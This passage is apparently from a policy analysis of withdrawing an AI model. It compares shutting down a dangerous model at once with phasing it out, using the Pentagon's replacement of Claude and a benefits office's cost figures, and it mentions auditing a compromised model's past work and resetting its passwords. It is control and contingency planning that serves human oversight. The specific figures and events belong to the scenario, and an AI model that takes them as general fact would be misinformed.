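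If the Pentagon had switched Claude off on 27 February, its exposure would have fallen to hours, but the outage would have been longer. Stanley estimated that the move away from Claude in the Iran operations could not begin until after 17 April, so those users would have had no model for at least seven weeks. With an approved standby, the Pentagon could have avoided both the long exposure and the long outage.

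The benefits office would do better to stop using a dangerous model at once than to phase it out, even if it has no substitute. By the office's own figures, an unsafe model would do $2 million of harm a day, or $428 million over 214 days. Going without any model would cost $150,000 a day, or about $32 million over the same period. If a model is only losing its contract, continuing to use it does almost no harm, and a phase-out is clearly better.

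The Pentagon's 28 weeks are therefore a poor guide to how long an emergency withdrawal would take. Nobody was rushing to stop a dangerous model, and many of the delays occurred because people had time to wait. If lives had been at risk, the department could probably have disabled Claude much faster, but it would then have had to cope with an outage. The phase-out largely avoided one because users could keep working with Claude while others built the replacement. Users could also compare the two models' answers and copy their old prompts. Investigators also did not have to search Claude's past work for harmful decisions or reset the passwords it had used, as they would after an attack.
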